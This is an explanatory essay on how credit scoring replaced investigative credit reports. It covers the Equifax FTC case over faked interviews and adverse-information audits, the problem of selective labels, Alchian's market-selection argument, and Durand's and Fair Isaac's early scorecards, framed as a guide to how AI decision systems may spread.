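# How competition spread credit scoring, and what that history predicts for AI decision systems

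## How lenders judge borrowers, and what competition can select for

Credit scoring is a method of deciding who gets a loan. A lender, or a firm working for it, studies the records of past borrowers, works out which facts about them were associated with repayment, and turns those facts into points. A new applicant's credit score is the total of their points. Before scoring, lenders had relied since the 1840s on written reports about people's character and on the judgment of their own staff. American department stores and finance companies (firms that make small cash loans) began to use scores in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers used them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007).

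Credit scoring may have spread because it predicted repayment better, because it cost less, or because it made lenders' decisions easier to record and defend. The reason matters outside lending too. Companies and governments now buy AI decision systems (software that uses machine learning or a language model to make decisions about people), and they often cannot see directly whether a decision was right.

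### One application, three judgments

Suppose a barber asks an American bank for a loan in 1977. He has held his job for six years and lived at his address for two. He earns $800 a month and owes nothing to finance companies. He has one bad mark on file at a credit bureau, a company that keeps files of people's debts, payments and public records and sells them to lenders.

An investigator would ask people about the barber. The U.S. Code (2011) defines an investigative report as one on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", drawn from interviews with neighbours, friends or associates. The investigator would give the bank a page of prose, perhaps reporting that the barber keeps regular hours or that a neighbour thinks he drinks.

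The trade taught credit managers to judge applicants by the "three C's": character, capital (what the applicant owns) and capacity (experience and a record of earning). Lauer (2008) found in *The Good Consumer*, a history of credit reporting, that a trade manual from 1951 still ranked character first. Managers also had cruder rules. *Lenders know the score*, an article in the British newspaper The Independent, mentions a rule in the United States against lending to beauticians, bartenders or barbers. The Federal Reserve calls this kind of lending a judgmental system and describes its criteria as hurdles, so a lender may reject an applicant who fails one without considering the others. Two loan officers with different experience may also look at different facts and disagree.

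With a scorecard, a clerk looks up each answer in a table and adds. Poon (2012), in *What Lenders See*, reproduces a sample scorecard that Fair Isaac, the Californian company behind the first commercial ones, printed for its customers in 1977. With a few more details filled in, the barber does like this:

| Fact | The barber's answer | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years on job | Six | 38 |
| Finance company loans | None | 22 |
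| Department store accounts | One | 15 |
| Years at address | Two | 30 |
| Bank accounts | Checking and savings | 34 |
| Income | $800 | 47 |
| Worst credit bureau rating | One bad mark | −13 |
| Inquiries in six months | One | 10 |
| **Total** | | **183** |

Totals on this table can range from 60 to 261. He lost 13 points for his bureau file, where a clean one would have earned him 16, but his steady job and bank accounts make up for it. They could not if he had to pass each test separately. The table has no line for occupation. It also gives 35 points to someone less than a year in a job and 30 to someone who has been there three years, a rule few managers would have come up with.

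### Default, cutoffs and two kinds of error

Each method is a guess at whether the barber will default, meaning fail to repay as agreed. To make default countable, lenders commonly treat an account as "bad" once a payment is at least ninety days late or something worse happens, such as bankruptcy. Each lender also chooses a cutoff, the lowest score it will accept. The barber gets his loan if the bank's cutoff is 170 but not if it is 190.

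Wherever a lender sets the cutoff, it will refuse some people who would have repaid and accept some who do not. A higher cutoff means fewer bad loans but more refusals of people who would have repaid. The national credit bureaus calculate FICO, Fair Isaac's best-known score, from their own files using models that Fair Isaac developed. According to Fair Isaac figures reported by the Federal Reserve, about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people who scored below 520, compared with less than 1 percent among those who scored 760 or above. A lender that refuses everyone in the low group therefore turns away about sixty people who would have kept up their payments for every forty who would not.

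It can make sense for a lender to reject applicants who would probably repay. Suppose a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $1,000. If *p* is the chance of repayment, lending is profitable on average only when 100*p* is greater than 1,000(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above about 91 percent. Lending to a hundred applicants who each have an 85 percent chance of repaying would, on average, earn $8,500 from repaid loans and lose $15,000 to defaults. A lender that knew these odds exactly would turn all of them away, including the 85 or so who would have repaid.

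A lender can see its bad loans in its own books but not its wrongful refusals, because nobody learns how a loan would have gone if the lender never made it. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the general case, in which the decision about a person determines whether anyone observes that person's outcome. Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of those 600 default. It knows that 5 percent of its loans failed, but its records would be the same whether 40 or 300 of the 400 people it refused would have defaulted. Fair Isaac's figure for scores below 520 has the same gap, since it covers only people to whom some lender gave an account.

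Selective labels make accuracy hard to measure, even for a lender that wants to measure it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit algorithms on approved applicants misstated both their accuracy and their fairness for applicants as a whole. Retraining on accepted cases can also go wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which every accepted case turns out well. A decision-maker who refits the model to those cases alone will always find that the largest weight the model allows fits best, because the data contain no refused cases that would favor a smaller one. Lenders have a remedy called reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes, for instance by reweighting the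 accepted cases or extrapolating from them. But this requires an assumption about refused applicants that data on accepted ones cannot confirm. The problem is worse where earlier decisions depended on something nobody recorded, such as a loan officer's impression of the applicant.

### What a buyer may select for

A lender choosing among these methods may care about accuracy, cost and legibility. Accuracy measures how well a system serves its intended purpose, telling who will repay, by comparing its judgments with what later happens in cases not used to build it. Legibility is how easily outsiders such as managers, regulators, courts and investors can record, compare and check a decision.

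A scoring system is expensive to develop, but the Federal Reserve notes that running it on a few million cases costs little more than running it on a few hundred. The cost of investigation rises with every report, because each one takes an investigator's time. Equifax, one of the largest sellers of investigative reports, timed its staff in 1973 and calculated an average of about 30 minutes for a basic report on an applicant for life or car insurance, according to the record of a Federal Trade Commission case against the company (FTC 1980).

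Scoring is legible because anyone with the table and the application can recompute the barber's score of 183, which nobody can do with a credit manager's impression of him. Federal equal credit rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) define a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically". But legibility is older than scoring. Lauer describes the first credit reporting organisations as imposing "protocols of legibility" on the marketplace by turning local opinion into text and later into ratings.

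A single system can serve all of these aims. A fixed rule takes little work to apply, is easy to check, and may predict well. At Equifax in the 1970s, these aims conflicted. The FTC's administrative law judge found that a substantial number of investigators could not finish their caseload in a normal working day if they followed company procedure. Some hurried through interviews, and some listed sources they had never contacted. Faked reports took less time to produce, and managers could not tell from reading a report whether the interviews had taken place.

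The company's audits worked against accuracy in another way. Equifax ranked its branches partly by how much adverse information they turned up. Commissioner Michael Pertschuk (1980) wrote in *Opinion of the Commission* that the audits rewarded staff for finding adverse information, and that some of it in the resulting reports was false. Equifax called the audits a training tool, but whatever the motive, head office could count adverse items more easily than true ones.

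Scorecards involved compromises too. Poon found that Fair Isaac kept its tables to about ten or twelve questions because clerks in small loan offices had to add up the points by hand, so ease of use came ahead of statistical sophistication. *What Lenders See*, a page on her later work from the research institute Data & Society, makes the stronger claim that military-trained engineers invented scoring to automate a process, not to predict what private individuals would do. If she is right, low cost was part of the purpose from the start.

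A score that serves the lender's purpose may not serve the applicant's or the public's. In the example above, a wrongful refusal costs the lender $100, while the applicant may go without a car. The National Consumer Law Center (2022), an advocacy group, told Congress that the paying clients of credit bureaus are creditors and debt collectors, not consumers. Senator William Proxmire had made a similar point in a 1969 speech that Pertschuk quotes. Even if the files of the credit reporting agencies were 99 percent accurate, which he doubted, the remaining 1 percent meant over a million people, who would not be content with an error rate that the industry might accept. The public may have other aims. Congress has forbidden lenders to use race, sex or marital status in a score, even where they would improve its predictions.

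### How a practice can spread without proof

Market selection occurs when a practice spreads because its users gain customers, profit or protection, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. The classic argument that this can happen comes from the economist Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian wrote that firms cannot maximise profit in any useful sense because they cannot foresee what their choices will bring. Competition still eliminates firms that make losses and leaves the profitable ones, whatever the reasoning behind their choices.

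Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer might call them wise, though they were lucky. Even a long run of success can be luck. In an example Alchian takes from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the early winner is back to even. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

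Two other parts of the argument apply to lending. A firm survives by beating its actual competitors, so a mediocre method can win against worse ones. Firms also copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, partly because a copied rule spares them from making their own decisions, which become "inexcusable" if they turn out wrong. A credit manager who adopts what the leading lenders use can defend the choice by pointing to them, even if those lenders never tested it.

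Competition rewards accurate lending decisions because bad loans lose money, but profit also depends on how much the decisions cost to make. Suppose two lenders each receive 10,000 applications. One pays loan officers $15 an application and the other pays clerks with a scorecard $2, a saving of $130,000. If the scorecard lets through 50 more bad loans at a loss of $1,000 each, the lender using it is still $80,000 ahead. If each bad loan loses $10,000, the lender with loan officers does much better. Competition should therefore favor accuracy more strongly where loans are large. In 2007 the Federal Reserve did describe human judgment as still the only practical approach for multimillion-dollar business loans, although the reason it gave was that each such loan is complex and unlike the others. Poon also distinguishes between showing that a scorecard reduces default and showing that it raises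 profit.

*One analogy can hide another* (2009) reports that evolutionary economists claim Alchian's article as a founding text, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, stress that markets "adopt" the firms that best fit their environment, which lets economists make useful predictions about firms that do not calculate well. Even on that reading, the market adopts whole firms, so a lender with good locations and cheap funds can keep using a poor method of judging applicants for a long time.

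A practice can also outlast the conditions that favoured it through lock-in, where the expense and effort of switching keep a standard in place even if a better one exists. Alchian compares trial and error to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down. A lender whose contracts, software and staff training all assume one kind of score has much the same problem, because it would have to change them before it could benefit from a better score.

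### Evidence that can separate the explanations

The success of scoring is compatible with all of these explanations, so supporting any of them requires other evidence from each period. Sellers' advertising is one source, since a seller who talks mainly about saved labour presumably thinks buyers want to save labour. What buyers measured is better evidence, because measuring takes effort. A lender that tracked its cost per application but never checked its predictions against new cases was probably not choosing on accuracy, whatever it told the public. It also matters who bore the harm from errors, because buyers have good reason to correct mistakes that lose them money and much less reason to correct those that harm only applicants.

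The remaining test is what evidence of accuracy existed when lenders adopted a system. For credit reports there seems to have been little. Proxmire told the Senate in 1969 that nobody had made a definitive study of how accurate the agencies' files were, more than a century after the first agencies opened. (He was asking whether the facts in the files were true, which is a narrower question than whether they predicted repayment.)

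This last test is easy to misuse. A lack of proof at the time of adoption is some evidence of why lenders bought a system, but very little evidence of how well it worked. Lenders may have had good results in unpublished records, or a scorecard may have predicted well before anyone checked. In Alchian's example, one of the roads had petrol even though none of the travellers had any evidence about the roads.

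## Investigators and written reports, 1841 to 1982

In the early nineteenth century, an American storekeeper could buy stock on credit with little more than a letter of reference. Financial History (2017) describes how a respected storekeeper, local lawyer or minister would vouch for the applicant's character. This worked fairly well except in downturns, when trouble spread from firm to firm along the chain of credit.

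### Reports and rating books

Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant and abolitionist, saw his business fail in the panic of 1837. Bunk's *Rate the Room* recounts that four years later he founded the Mercantile Agency in New York to sell merchants independent assessments of other firms. Emory University's *This Day in Business History* gives the date as 20 July 1841 and says the agency collected sales estimates and information on whether firms could pay their bills. Its correspondents, many of them lawyers, sent in written opinions of the merchants in their towns. A storekeeper had chosen who wrote his letter of reference, but he did not choose the correspondent who assessed him. The agency sold its assessments to the suppliers who had to decide whether to trust him.

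John M. Bradstreet started a rival firm in Cincinnati in 1849 and soon began printing his assessments. A chronology in SNAC's *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc* dates his first published credit reports to 1852, while Dun & Bradstreet Israel's *The History of Dun & Bradstreet* dates the first book of commercial ratings to two years after the firm's founding, which would be 1851. The Mercantile Agency published its own Reference Book in February 1859. Benjamin Douglass still ran the agency then, though historians usually associate the book with his brother-in-law, Robert Graham Dun, who took over a few months later. The two firms merged in 1933.

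So Bradstreet published ratings seven or eight years before the older agency did. That order is consistent with the view that his books forced the older agency to follow, but it doesn't prove it, and seven years is a slow response to a competitor who was taking customers away.

A printed rating was easier to use than a written report, because a clerk in any subscriber's office could look it up and two clerks would find the same answer. To check whether the ratings were accurate, someone would have had to compare one year's ratings with the business failures of the next few years, and it is not clear that anyone did so before suppliers came to rely on the books. Even a close match would have been hard to interpret, because a merchant with a poor rating would have had trouble getting credit and might have failed for that reason.

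### Retail Credit and its customers

Reports on ordinary consumers developed separately. In Atlanta, at the end of the 1890s, the Woolford brothers began compiling lists of local people who were good and bad credit risks. Their firm, the Retail Credit Company, soon found that insurers were better customers than shopkeepers. It began selling reports to automobile liability insurers in 1908, according to *Equifax Inc*, a company history on Encyclopedia.com. It had only seven branches then, but it advertised a "National Inspection Service" with reliable reports of uniform quality. By 1913 it had designed a special form for its investigators to fill in about car insurance applicants. By 1915 the original lists of Atlanta credit risks had dwindled to almost nothing.

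The advertisement suggests that insurers wanted uniform reports. An underwriter (the employee who decides whether to insure someone) might read reports from dozens of towns in a day and would never meet the investigators, and uniform reports made that job possible. A company could also promise uniformity in 1908 without knowing whether its reports predicted accidents.

The firm was renamed Equifax in 1976. By then credit was a small part of the business. It produced over twenty million reports a year, most of them about applicants for life, health, fire, property and car insurance, according to *Equifax Inc., a Corporation, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (Circuit Judge Vance, 1982). In 1974 it had about 17,000 customers and 4,600 salaried investigators, whom it called field representatives. Employers bought reports on job applicants, and lenders bought reports on borrowers'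 finances and payment history. Insurers also paid the company to investigate claims.

Investigators asked about health, drinking, driving, money, arrests and morals. Pertschuk, who wrote the Federal Trade Commission's 1980 opinion on the company, cites reports that called people fast and careless drivers or said that others had "questioned" their morals. The answers often came from neighbours, who could be mistaken. Pertschuk points out that a person having a diabetic reaction can look drunk. In its instructions, the company suggested that investigators who could not check police records write that there was "talk in the community" of difficulties with the police. The Commission found this reliance on lay sources troubling but had too little evidence to say when it became unreasonable.

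Retail Credit's investigators did not always tell people whom they worked for. Some said they were calling "for" an insurance company and never mentioned Retail Credit, partly because the name made people think the inquiry was about a loan. Until 1966 the company also told investigators to visit injured claimants on a pretext, such as looking for somebody who lived nearby, so that they could see how badly hurt the claimants seemed. The Commission ruled both practices deceptive. It also found that the company kept what people told it and reused it in reports for other customers, which somebody answering questions about a neighbour's car insurance would have had no reason to expect.

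### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. Despite its name, the Act covers reports that insurers and employers use to make decisions about people, as well as those that lenders use, so it applied to most of Retail Credit's business.

Its central rule requires agencies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information in a report. Congress did not make agencies liable for every mistake. Proxmire, who introduced the bill in the Senate, said it would be unrealistic to expect them to be right in every case. Pertschuk read the rule as requiring more than some care but less than perfection. He wrote that an agency should have a strong justification for not using the best available procedure for producing accurate reports.

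As in Proxmire's 1969 speech, accuracy here means that the reported facts are true, not that they predict repayment. If a neighbour did see the barber from the earlier example drunk on Saturday, the report may include it, whether or not people who drink on Saturdays are worse at repaying loans.

The other main rules let the subject of a report find and correct mistakes. If the bank had turned the barber down because of a report, it would have had to give him the name and address of the agency that wrote it. If he asked, the agency would have had to tell him the "nature and substance" of everything in his file except medical information. It could withhold the names of people interviewed for an investigative report, so he might learn that somebody had called him a drinker but not who. If he disputed this, the agency would have had to investigate again within a reasonable time, unless it had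 good grounds to think the dispute frivolous or irrelevant. It would have had to delete anything that proved wrong or that it could no longer verify. If the disagreement remained, he could add a short statement of his side, which the agency would have had to include or summarise in later reports. In most cases the agency also had to leave out adverse information more than seven years old.

The U.S. Code imposes two further duties for investigative reports. Whoever orders one must generally tell the person in writing, within three days, that an investigation may take place, and must describe its nature and scope if the person asks. An agency must verify adverse information from an earlier investigative report again before reusing it, unless the information is a public record or less than three months old.

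As Vance notes, Congress refused to let the Federal Trade Commission write detailed rules under the Act, so the Commission could only bring cases. Its case against Retail Credit became the main test of what "reasonable procedures" meant for a company that sold reports based on interviews.

### The case against the company

The Commission issued its complaint in February 1974, after a nationwide investigation that had lasted more than two years. At the hearings, which ran from 1975 to 1977, 317 witnesses testified, and 221 of them were current or former employees. Theodor von Brand, an administrative law judge (a judge who tries cases inside an agency), gave his decision in November 1977. Both sides appealed to the commissioners, who issued their own opinion in December 1980. Equifax then took one part of it to a federal appeals court. The three rulings differed on the points that matter most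 here:

| Practice | Judge, 1977 | Commission, 1980 | Appeals court, 1982 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caseload targets for investigators | Unlawful | Lawful | Not at issue |
| Ranking branches by adverse information | Unlawful, because the figures were unreliable | Unlawful, because such rankings invite distortion | Evidence too weak; ban lifted |
| Incomplete disclosure to the people reported on | Unlawful | Unlawful | Equifax did not appeal |
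| Health and arrest information from neighbours | No violation shown | No violation shown | Not at issue |

### Caseloads and faked sources

Each salaried investigator had a monthly revenue target. The company calculated it by dividing the sum of the investigator's salary and expenses by a "reporting standard", a fraction that varied with the office and the investigator's length of service. The Federal Trade Commission's *Initial Decision*, von Brand's 1977 ruling, includes an example for one common type of office, in which the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, used an average salary of $610 a month and a standard of 0.505. Those figures give a target of about $1,200 a month before expenses, which raised it further. A basic life insurance report sold for around $5, so bringing in $1,200 would take some 240 reports a month, or eleven every working day.

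The company's evidence that this was possible was its 1973 time study, the source of the half-hour average. Analysts with stopwatches each followed an investigator for a full day. They timed 188 life reports, which averaged 28.8 minutes, and 275 car insurance reports, which averaged 31.3. Andersen recalculated these averages as about 27 and 29 minutes. At half an hour each, eleven reports take five and a half hours, and Andersen concluded that the company's standards were reasonable.

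The study was weaker than it looked. It covered 88 investigators out of 5,145, and branch managers picked them. The guidelines excluded trainees and tended to exclude the fastest and slowest workers. Managers also had instructions to avoid long rural circuits, which were an important part of many investigators' work. One manager said he had taken people from units where work was light. He had also included a slow worker so that the man might see from the timings where his time was going. Some of those timed seem to have thought they were being assessed. One asked the analyst how she had done, and apologised when he said she was very average.

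Cross-examination then revealed a false assumption in Andersen's own analysis, which treated all offices of the common type as charging one price for each report when they in fact charged several. Andersen recalculated one of its two main tables and abandoned the other, the only one that covered the whole company. The judge accepted that the company had been ahead of its time in trying to measure service work in this way, but he found too little evidence to apply the averages to all its offices. Even a reliable average would not have settled the matter, because investigators with difficult territories or less skill may fall behind even if a typical investigator can finish on time.

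The other side relied on testimony, mainly from sixteen former employees. Several gave figures for their own conduct. One had faked a source in roughly one case out of fifteen, and another two or three times a month. A third said that 30 percent of his cases listed people he had not seen. The highest figure came from a witness who had failed to interview the listed sources about 75 percent of the time. Neither an average of these numbers nor any one of them can be treated as the company's rate, because the government's lawyers had called these witnesses for what they had to admit, and sixteen people are a tiny fraction of a staff of thousands. Two of the Commission's witnesses had lost their jobs for falsifying reports. The judge nevertheless believed the former employees. He also heard that colleagues swapped stories about faking and told each other that the job was virtually impossible.

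The company had a real defence. The Federal Trade Commission judge found that many investigators finished their caseload in a normal week while following the rules, and that many of these earned a bonus, though some worked overtime to get it. The company told its staff that listing a source they had not contacted was dishonest, and it generally dismissed people it caught. The Denver office appears to have been more lenient, depending on how much someone had made up. Supervisors also sometimes went out to ask listed sources whether anyone had interviewed them. This was the only reliable check, since a faked report could read just like a real one. But the branch paid for the supervisor's time, so a manager who wanted to catch more cheating had to spend more of the branch's budget. The judge concluded that supervision had not worked.

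He then reasoned that so many people would risk dismissal only if they could not do the work honestly. This does not quite follow, since some may have wanted to finish early. He accepted that some investigators were disorganised or unsuited to the job, but thought this made no difference. A company that hires many people who cannot cope with its workload will get inaccurate reports, whatever the reason.

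The commissioners accepted his findings of fact but reversed his legal conclusion. Investigators had mostly faked sources when they had nothing bad to report. They were careful when they found something damaging, and Pertschuk suggested this was probably because a person who lost a policy might demand to see the file and dispute it. Congress had written the Act to protect people from false adverse information. Since the caseload targets led mainly to false favourable information, the Commission held that the targets did not break the rule on accuracy.

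That may be sound law, but an insurer or lender that buys a favourable report based on no interviews learns nothing about the applicant and cannot tell the report from an honest one. Pertschuk thought there was "little reason to doubt" that customers could protect themselves against reports that left out bad news. They could have done so by comparing reports with later losses, if they kept the records and waited long enough.

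The company offered them a different sort of evidence. Under what it called the Monetary Savings Plan, it watched for events that would have cost an insurer money, such as a loss involving someone whose report had indicated the risk, and sent the insurer the news to demonstrate the value of its service. Several of these notices might well have impressed an insurer, even though it could not learn from them how many risks the reports had missed or how many people with bad reports never made a claim.

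### Audits that counted adverse information

Head office tried to measure the quality of reports. Its auditors sampled reports from each branch, checked them for completeness and clerical errors, and counted two kinds of adverse information. "Declinable" information might lead an insurer to turn an applicant down, and "protective" information might lead it to charge more. Neither kind had to be scandalous. Vance's examples are a teenage driver in the family and a life insurance applicant who goes parachuting. The company then ranked its branches in upper, middle and lower thirds.

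The amount of adverse information a branch reported was a fair indication of the work it had done, as long as nobody was trying to raise the number. Investigators who invented interviews usually wrote clean reports, and management took a long run of clean reports as a sign that someone might be faking. Finding and confirming adverse information also took longer than writing a clean report, so a branch that reported a normal amount of it had presumably sent people out to knock on doors.

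Branches did try to raise it. Audit results affected managers' bonuses and investigators' pay. One manager announced that nobody in a unit would get a raise until each member met the declinable objective. Another office put a supervisor on probation because his unit produced too little. A regional vice president complained to a branch in the bottom third that its staff weakened their findings by adding, for example, that a drunk-driving incident was the only one known or that a man had stopped drinking three months earlier. The Albuquerque branch manager wanted reports to "put the decline across" and told one of his smaller offices to drop phrases such as "it is believed". One former investigator testified that he made heavy drinkers sound a little worse than they were, and that he made up a number if his sources could not say how often they had seen someone drunk.

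The ranking was also statistically unsound. The samples were too small to judge individual branches, and everyone, including the company's president, agreed that the amount of adverse information varied with the territory and the type of report. An office in a town with few heavy drinkers could rank in the bottom third even if it did its job properly. In 1975 the company stopped producing results for individual branches, and the next year it stopped auditing adverse information altogether.

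Judge Von Brand and the commissioners both condemned the audits, but for different reasons. Von Brand objected to the small samples and unfair comparisons, so a better survey might have satisfied him. The commissioners thought that any ranking of this kind would tempt weaker employees to exaggerate. They forbade the company to reward staff for the amount of adverse information they produced, or to rank offices by it. They still let managers use an investigator's low figure as a reason to check whether that person was working carefully.

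### What people could find out about their own files

The Act's system of correction depends on people learning what their files contain. Equifax often went further than the law required, and from 1974 its policy was to let visitors to a branch look at their files. But the judge and the Commission also found cases in which staff had left out or softened the worst parts. One woman's report said that her former husband had stabbed her 22 times, but an employee told her that it mentioned a severe "run-in" with him.

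In another case, an insurer refused to insure a driver because of a report that he had a poor driving reputation. He disputed the report and brought a list of people who would vouch for him. The company did not investigate again. It argued that his complaint was frivolous, in part because it had already interviewed two of the people on the list.

The company had a subtler way around the seven-year limit. If a former employer offered adverse information too old to report, the investigator inserted a standard sentence saying that the Act prevented any further report on that period. Investigators used the sentence only when they were leaving out something bad, so an employer who read it could guess that they had found something.

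As with faking, it is hard to say how common any of this was. Equifax pointed out that the findings of incomplete disclosure rested on thirteen alleged violations in eleven of its more than two hundred branches. The Commission replied that a violation is still a violation even if most customers are treated properly. The findings were enough to justify an order, but they do not show that the company usually withheld information.

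### The appeal of 1982

Equifax challenged only the ban on rewarding and ranking staff by adverse information, and it won. The court accepted that the company had kept the tallies, that the statistics were flawed and that the tallies put subtle pressure on branches. But the Commission had searched nationwide for two years, and the judge had still found no report in the record containing falsified adverse information. Vance wrote that it was unreasonable to infer that a procedure was likely to cause errors when such an intensive search had found none. The court removed the two paragraphs containing the ban and left the rest of the order unchanged.

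Equifax had also argued that the Commission must always prove an actual inaccuracy before it can call a procedure unreasonable. The court left that question open and assumed, for the sake of argument, that the Commission need not. The decision therefore depended on how much to infer from a failed search. The commissioners had said that false adverse reports are hard to find even when they exist, and that proving their cause is even harder. The court answered that, at some point, a thorough search that finds nothing becomes evidence that there is little to find.

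The court was probably right about outright invention. Investigators had reason to fear being caught if they made up something damaging, and even the government's witnesses said they had avoided doing so. The former investigator who admitted making up drinking figures was an exception, but the court did not think his testimony outweighed the rest of the record.

A report can be exaggerated without containing a false statement. Suppose it mentions that a man was caught driving drunk but omits that this was his only known offence and that he has since stopped drinking. An investigator checking for falsehoods would pass the report, but an underwriter would get the wrong idea of the man. The memos show that managers asked for reports of this kind. They do not show how many investigators complied, and numerous employees testified that the audits had no effect on how they wrote. The court also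 noted that customers wanted complete reports, including all adverse information. This counts in the company's favour, but a customer who wanted complete information would presumably also want to know that the man had stopped drinking.

### Investigation as a baseline for scoring

The investigators' reports that scoring replaced set a low standard for a scorecard to meet. They were more personal than a score, but Retail Credit produced millions of them a year under revenue targets, at about $5 apiece for a basic one. Cost limited how many people an investigator could talk to, and for years the company judged the results partly by a number that its staff could raise without learning anything more about the applicant.

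It is less certain how far this applies to lending, because most of the evidence concerns insurance reports from one company, and lenders also relied on their own staff and on credit bureau files, which contained payment records and fewer neighbours' opinions. The case also did not test whether honest investigation worked. The Act required the facts in a report to be true, so in more than eight years of litigation nobody had to show that people with a poor driving reputation had more accidents, or that people whose neighbours thought they drank were less likely to pay their debts.

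## How the first statistical scorecards worked, 1941 to 1970

In 1941 the economist David Durand studied consumer loans for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research institute. He compared facts about borrowers with how their loans turned out. He wanted to know which facts on an ordinary loan application distinguished borrowers who had repaid from those who had not, and whether lenders could use those facts to choose future borrowers.

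### Durand's study of 7,200 loans

Durand describes his data in *Scope and Purpose of the Study* (1941), a chapter of the resulting book. Thirty-seven lenders supplied details from the applications for about 7,200 loans, including bank loans, small cash loans and loans for cars and appliances. The details included jobs, income and property, but not character or past payment record. Both were near the top when 126 bankers listed the factors other than income that they thought important, while how long someone had lived at an address came last of fifteen.

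Durand asked each lender for a sample of good loans and a roughly equal sample of bad ones. Bad loans were rare, so 200 files picked at random might have included only ten. Equal samples cannot show how common bad loans are, but they show how the two groups differ without anyone having to read thousands of files. In *How Risks Can Be Studied* (1941) he gives an example from a New England bank, with about 100 loans of each kind:

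| Years in occupation | Share of good loans | Share of bad loans | Bad share ÷ good share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3 | 22.2% | 30.0% | 1.4 |
| 3 to 6 | 19.2% | 30.0% | 1.6 |
| 6 to 10 | 13.1% | 18.0% | 1.4 |
| 10 or more | 45.5% | 22.0% | 0.5 |

The last column shows what Durand called the bad-loan relative. If 2 percent of all the bank's loans went bad, about 2.8 percent of its loans to people with under three years in their occupation did. He also calculated an "efficiency index" for each factor, on a scale from 0 to 100. Borrowers with less than ten years in their occupation had 78 percent of the bad loans and 54.5 percent of the good ones, so the index for time in occupation is the difference, 23.5. A bank that refused all these borrowers would avoid most of its bad loans but lose more than half of its good ones.

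Durand's *Summary of Findings* (1941) reports other differences between the groups. Good borrowers were more likely to have a bank account, and more likely to have lived at one address for a long time, which was the factor the bankers had ranked last. Women were better risks than men, which surprised several credit executives. Durand found no significant evidence that marital status or number of dependents mattered. The highest index in the study was 46, for the size of the down payment on a new car.

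Income hardly mattered in most of the cash loan samples, and this was not because the samples were small. *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* (1941) adds figures on some two million loans from Household Finance, a large lender, and the index for income was still only 9.6, which Durand regarded as practically zero. He suspected that lenders had already turned away people whose incomes were too low. If so, income could matter a great deal among all applicants but very little among those who got loans.

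Durand also combined several facts into a single rating. Under his first formula, bad loans were four times as common in the lowest-rated class as in the whole group, and a fifth as common in the highest-rated class.

He was much less sure that a lender could make money from it. In *Appraisal of Results* (1941) he imagines a lender that spends 15 percent of its income on collection and bad debts and 60 percent on everything else, a third of which it would have to pay even if it made fewer loans. Each $100 of income from a class of borrowers then brings $40 of avoidable running costs, which leaves $60 for collection and bad debts, four times the average of $15. If collection costs rise in line with bad loans, Durand's lowest class would about break even, and refusing it would make little difference to profits. He thought many lenders might reasonably conclude that this kind of analysis was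 not worth paying for.

### Spiegel's and the fifty letters

Later writers usually name Durand's study as the first use of statistics to select borrowers. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, points out that it is unclear whether the study influenced anyone who built a working system. Some retailers and lenders seem to have begun scoring applicants independently, perhaps as early as the 1940s. Spiegel's, a mail-order company in Chicago, reportedly had a system in the 1950s that Henry Wells designed. Teams of women operated it with boxes of punch cards and 42-pound calculating machines.

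Bill Fair and Earl Isaac came from outside the lending industry. They had worked at the Stanford Research Institute in California, and in 1956 they started a company with about $2,400 to sell operations research, the use of mathematics to improve practical decisions. One early job was a billing system for Carte Blanche, the Hilton hotels' credit card. The idea of scoring loan applicants came from Earl Follett, their first scientific employee, who had already worked on it.

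Fair and Isaac wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders, explaining how they might quote odds on an applicant and asking how this would work in practice. Only one replied, a local subsidiary of American Investment, then the fourth-largest finance company in the United States. Fair and Isaac were strangers to the lenders and had an idea but no product yet, so the lack of replies doesn't show that the other forty-nine had considered scoring and rejected it.

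By 1958 Fair Isaac had installed two scorecards at American Investment, one for the St. Louis area and one for Louisiana, whose borrowers it treated as a separate population. Poon found that by 1969 Fair Isaac had built seven regional scorecards covering the lender's 800 offices. American Investment presumably liked the results, since it kept buying, but we can't tell from this whether it was pleased with fewer bad debts or with cheaper decisions.

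### From old files to a table of points

Fair Isaac built each scorecard from the lender's old paper files. With help from the lender's managers, an analyst chose a few typical branches and searched their storage rooms for closed accounts. Each file had to show what the applicant had said when applying and how the account turned out. The analyst photographed the files page by page and mailed the film to California, where someone checked whether the pictures were readable. Larry Rosenberger, who later ran the company, made his first such trip in 1974, photographing ledger cards for Spiegel's, by then a customer.

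Office staff then translated the files into numerical codes. From the late 1960s, local women did this at home for seven to twenty cents a file. Lenders kept their records differently, so the women often had to work out what an entry meant before coding it. Others punched the codes onto cards for a computer. Fair later admitted that the company at first had very little idea how much data errors would affect the results.

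The analyst also had to decide which accounts to call bad. One missed payment might count, or two in a year, or only a complete failure to pay. An account that looked good might also go bad a few months later. Durand had run into the same problem when he asked banks for examples of loans that were more than ninety days late or worse. In one bank's sample, 90 percent of the bad loans had been late, but the bank had taken no further action, and some of the borrowers had later got new loans. The banker explained that he was short of really bad loans. A scorecard built from that sample would mostly have predicted lateness, which costs a lender much less than default.

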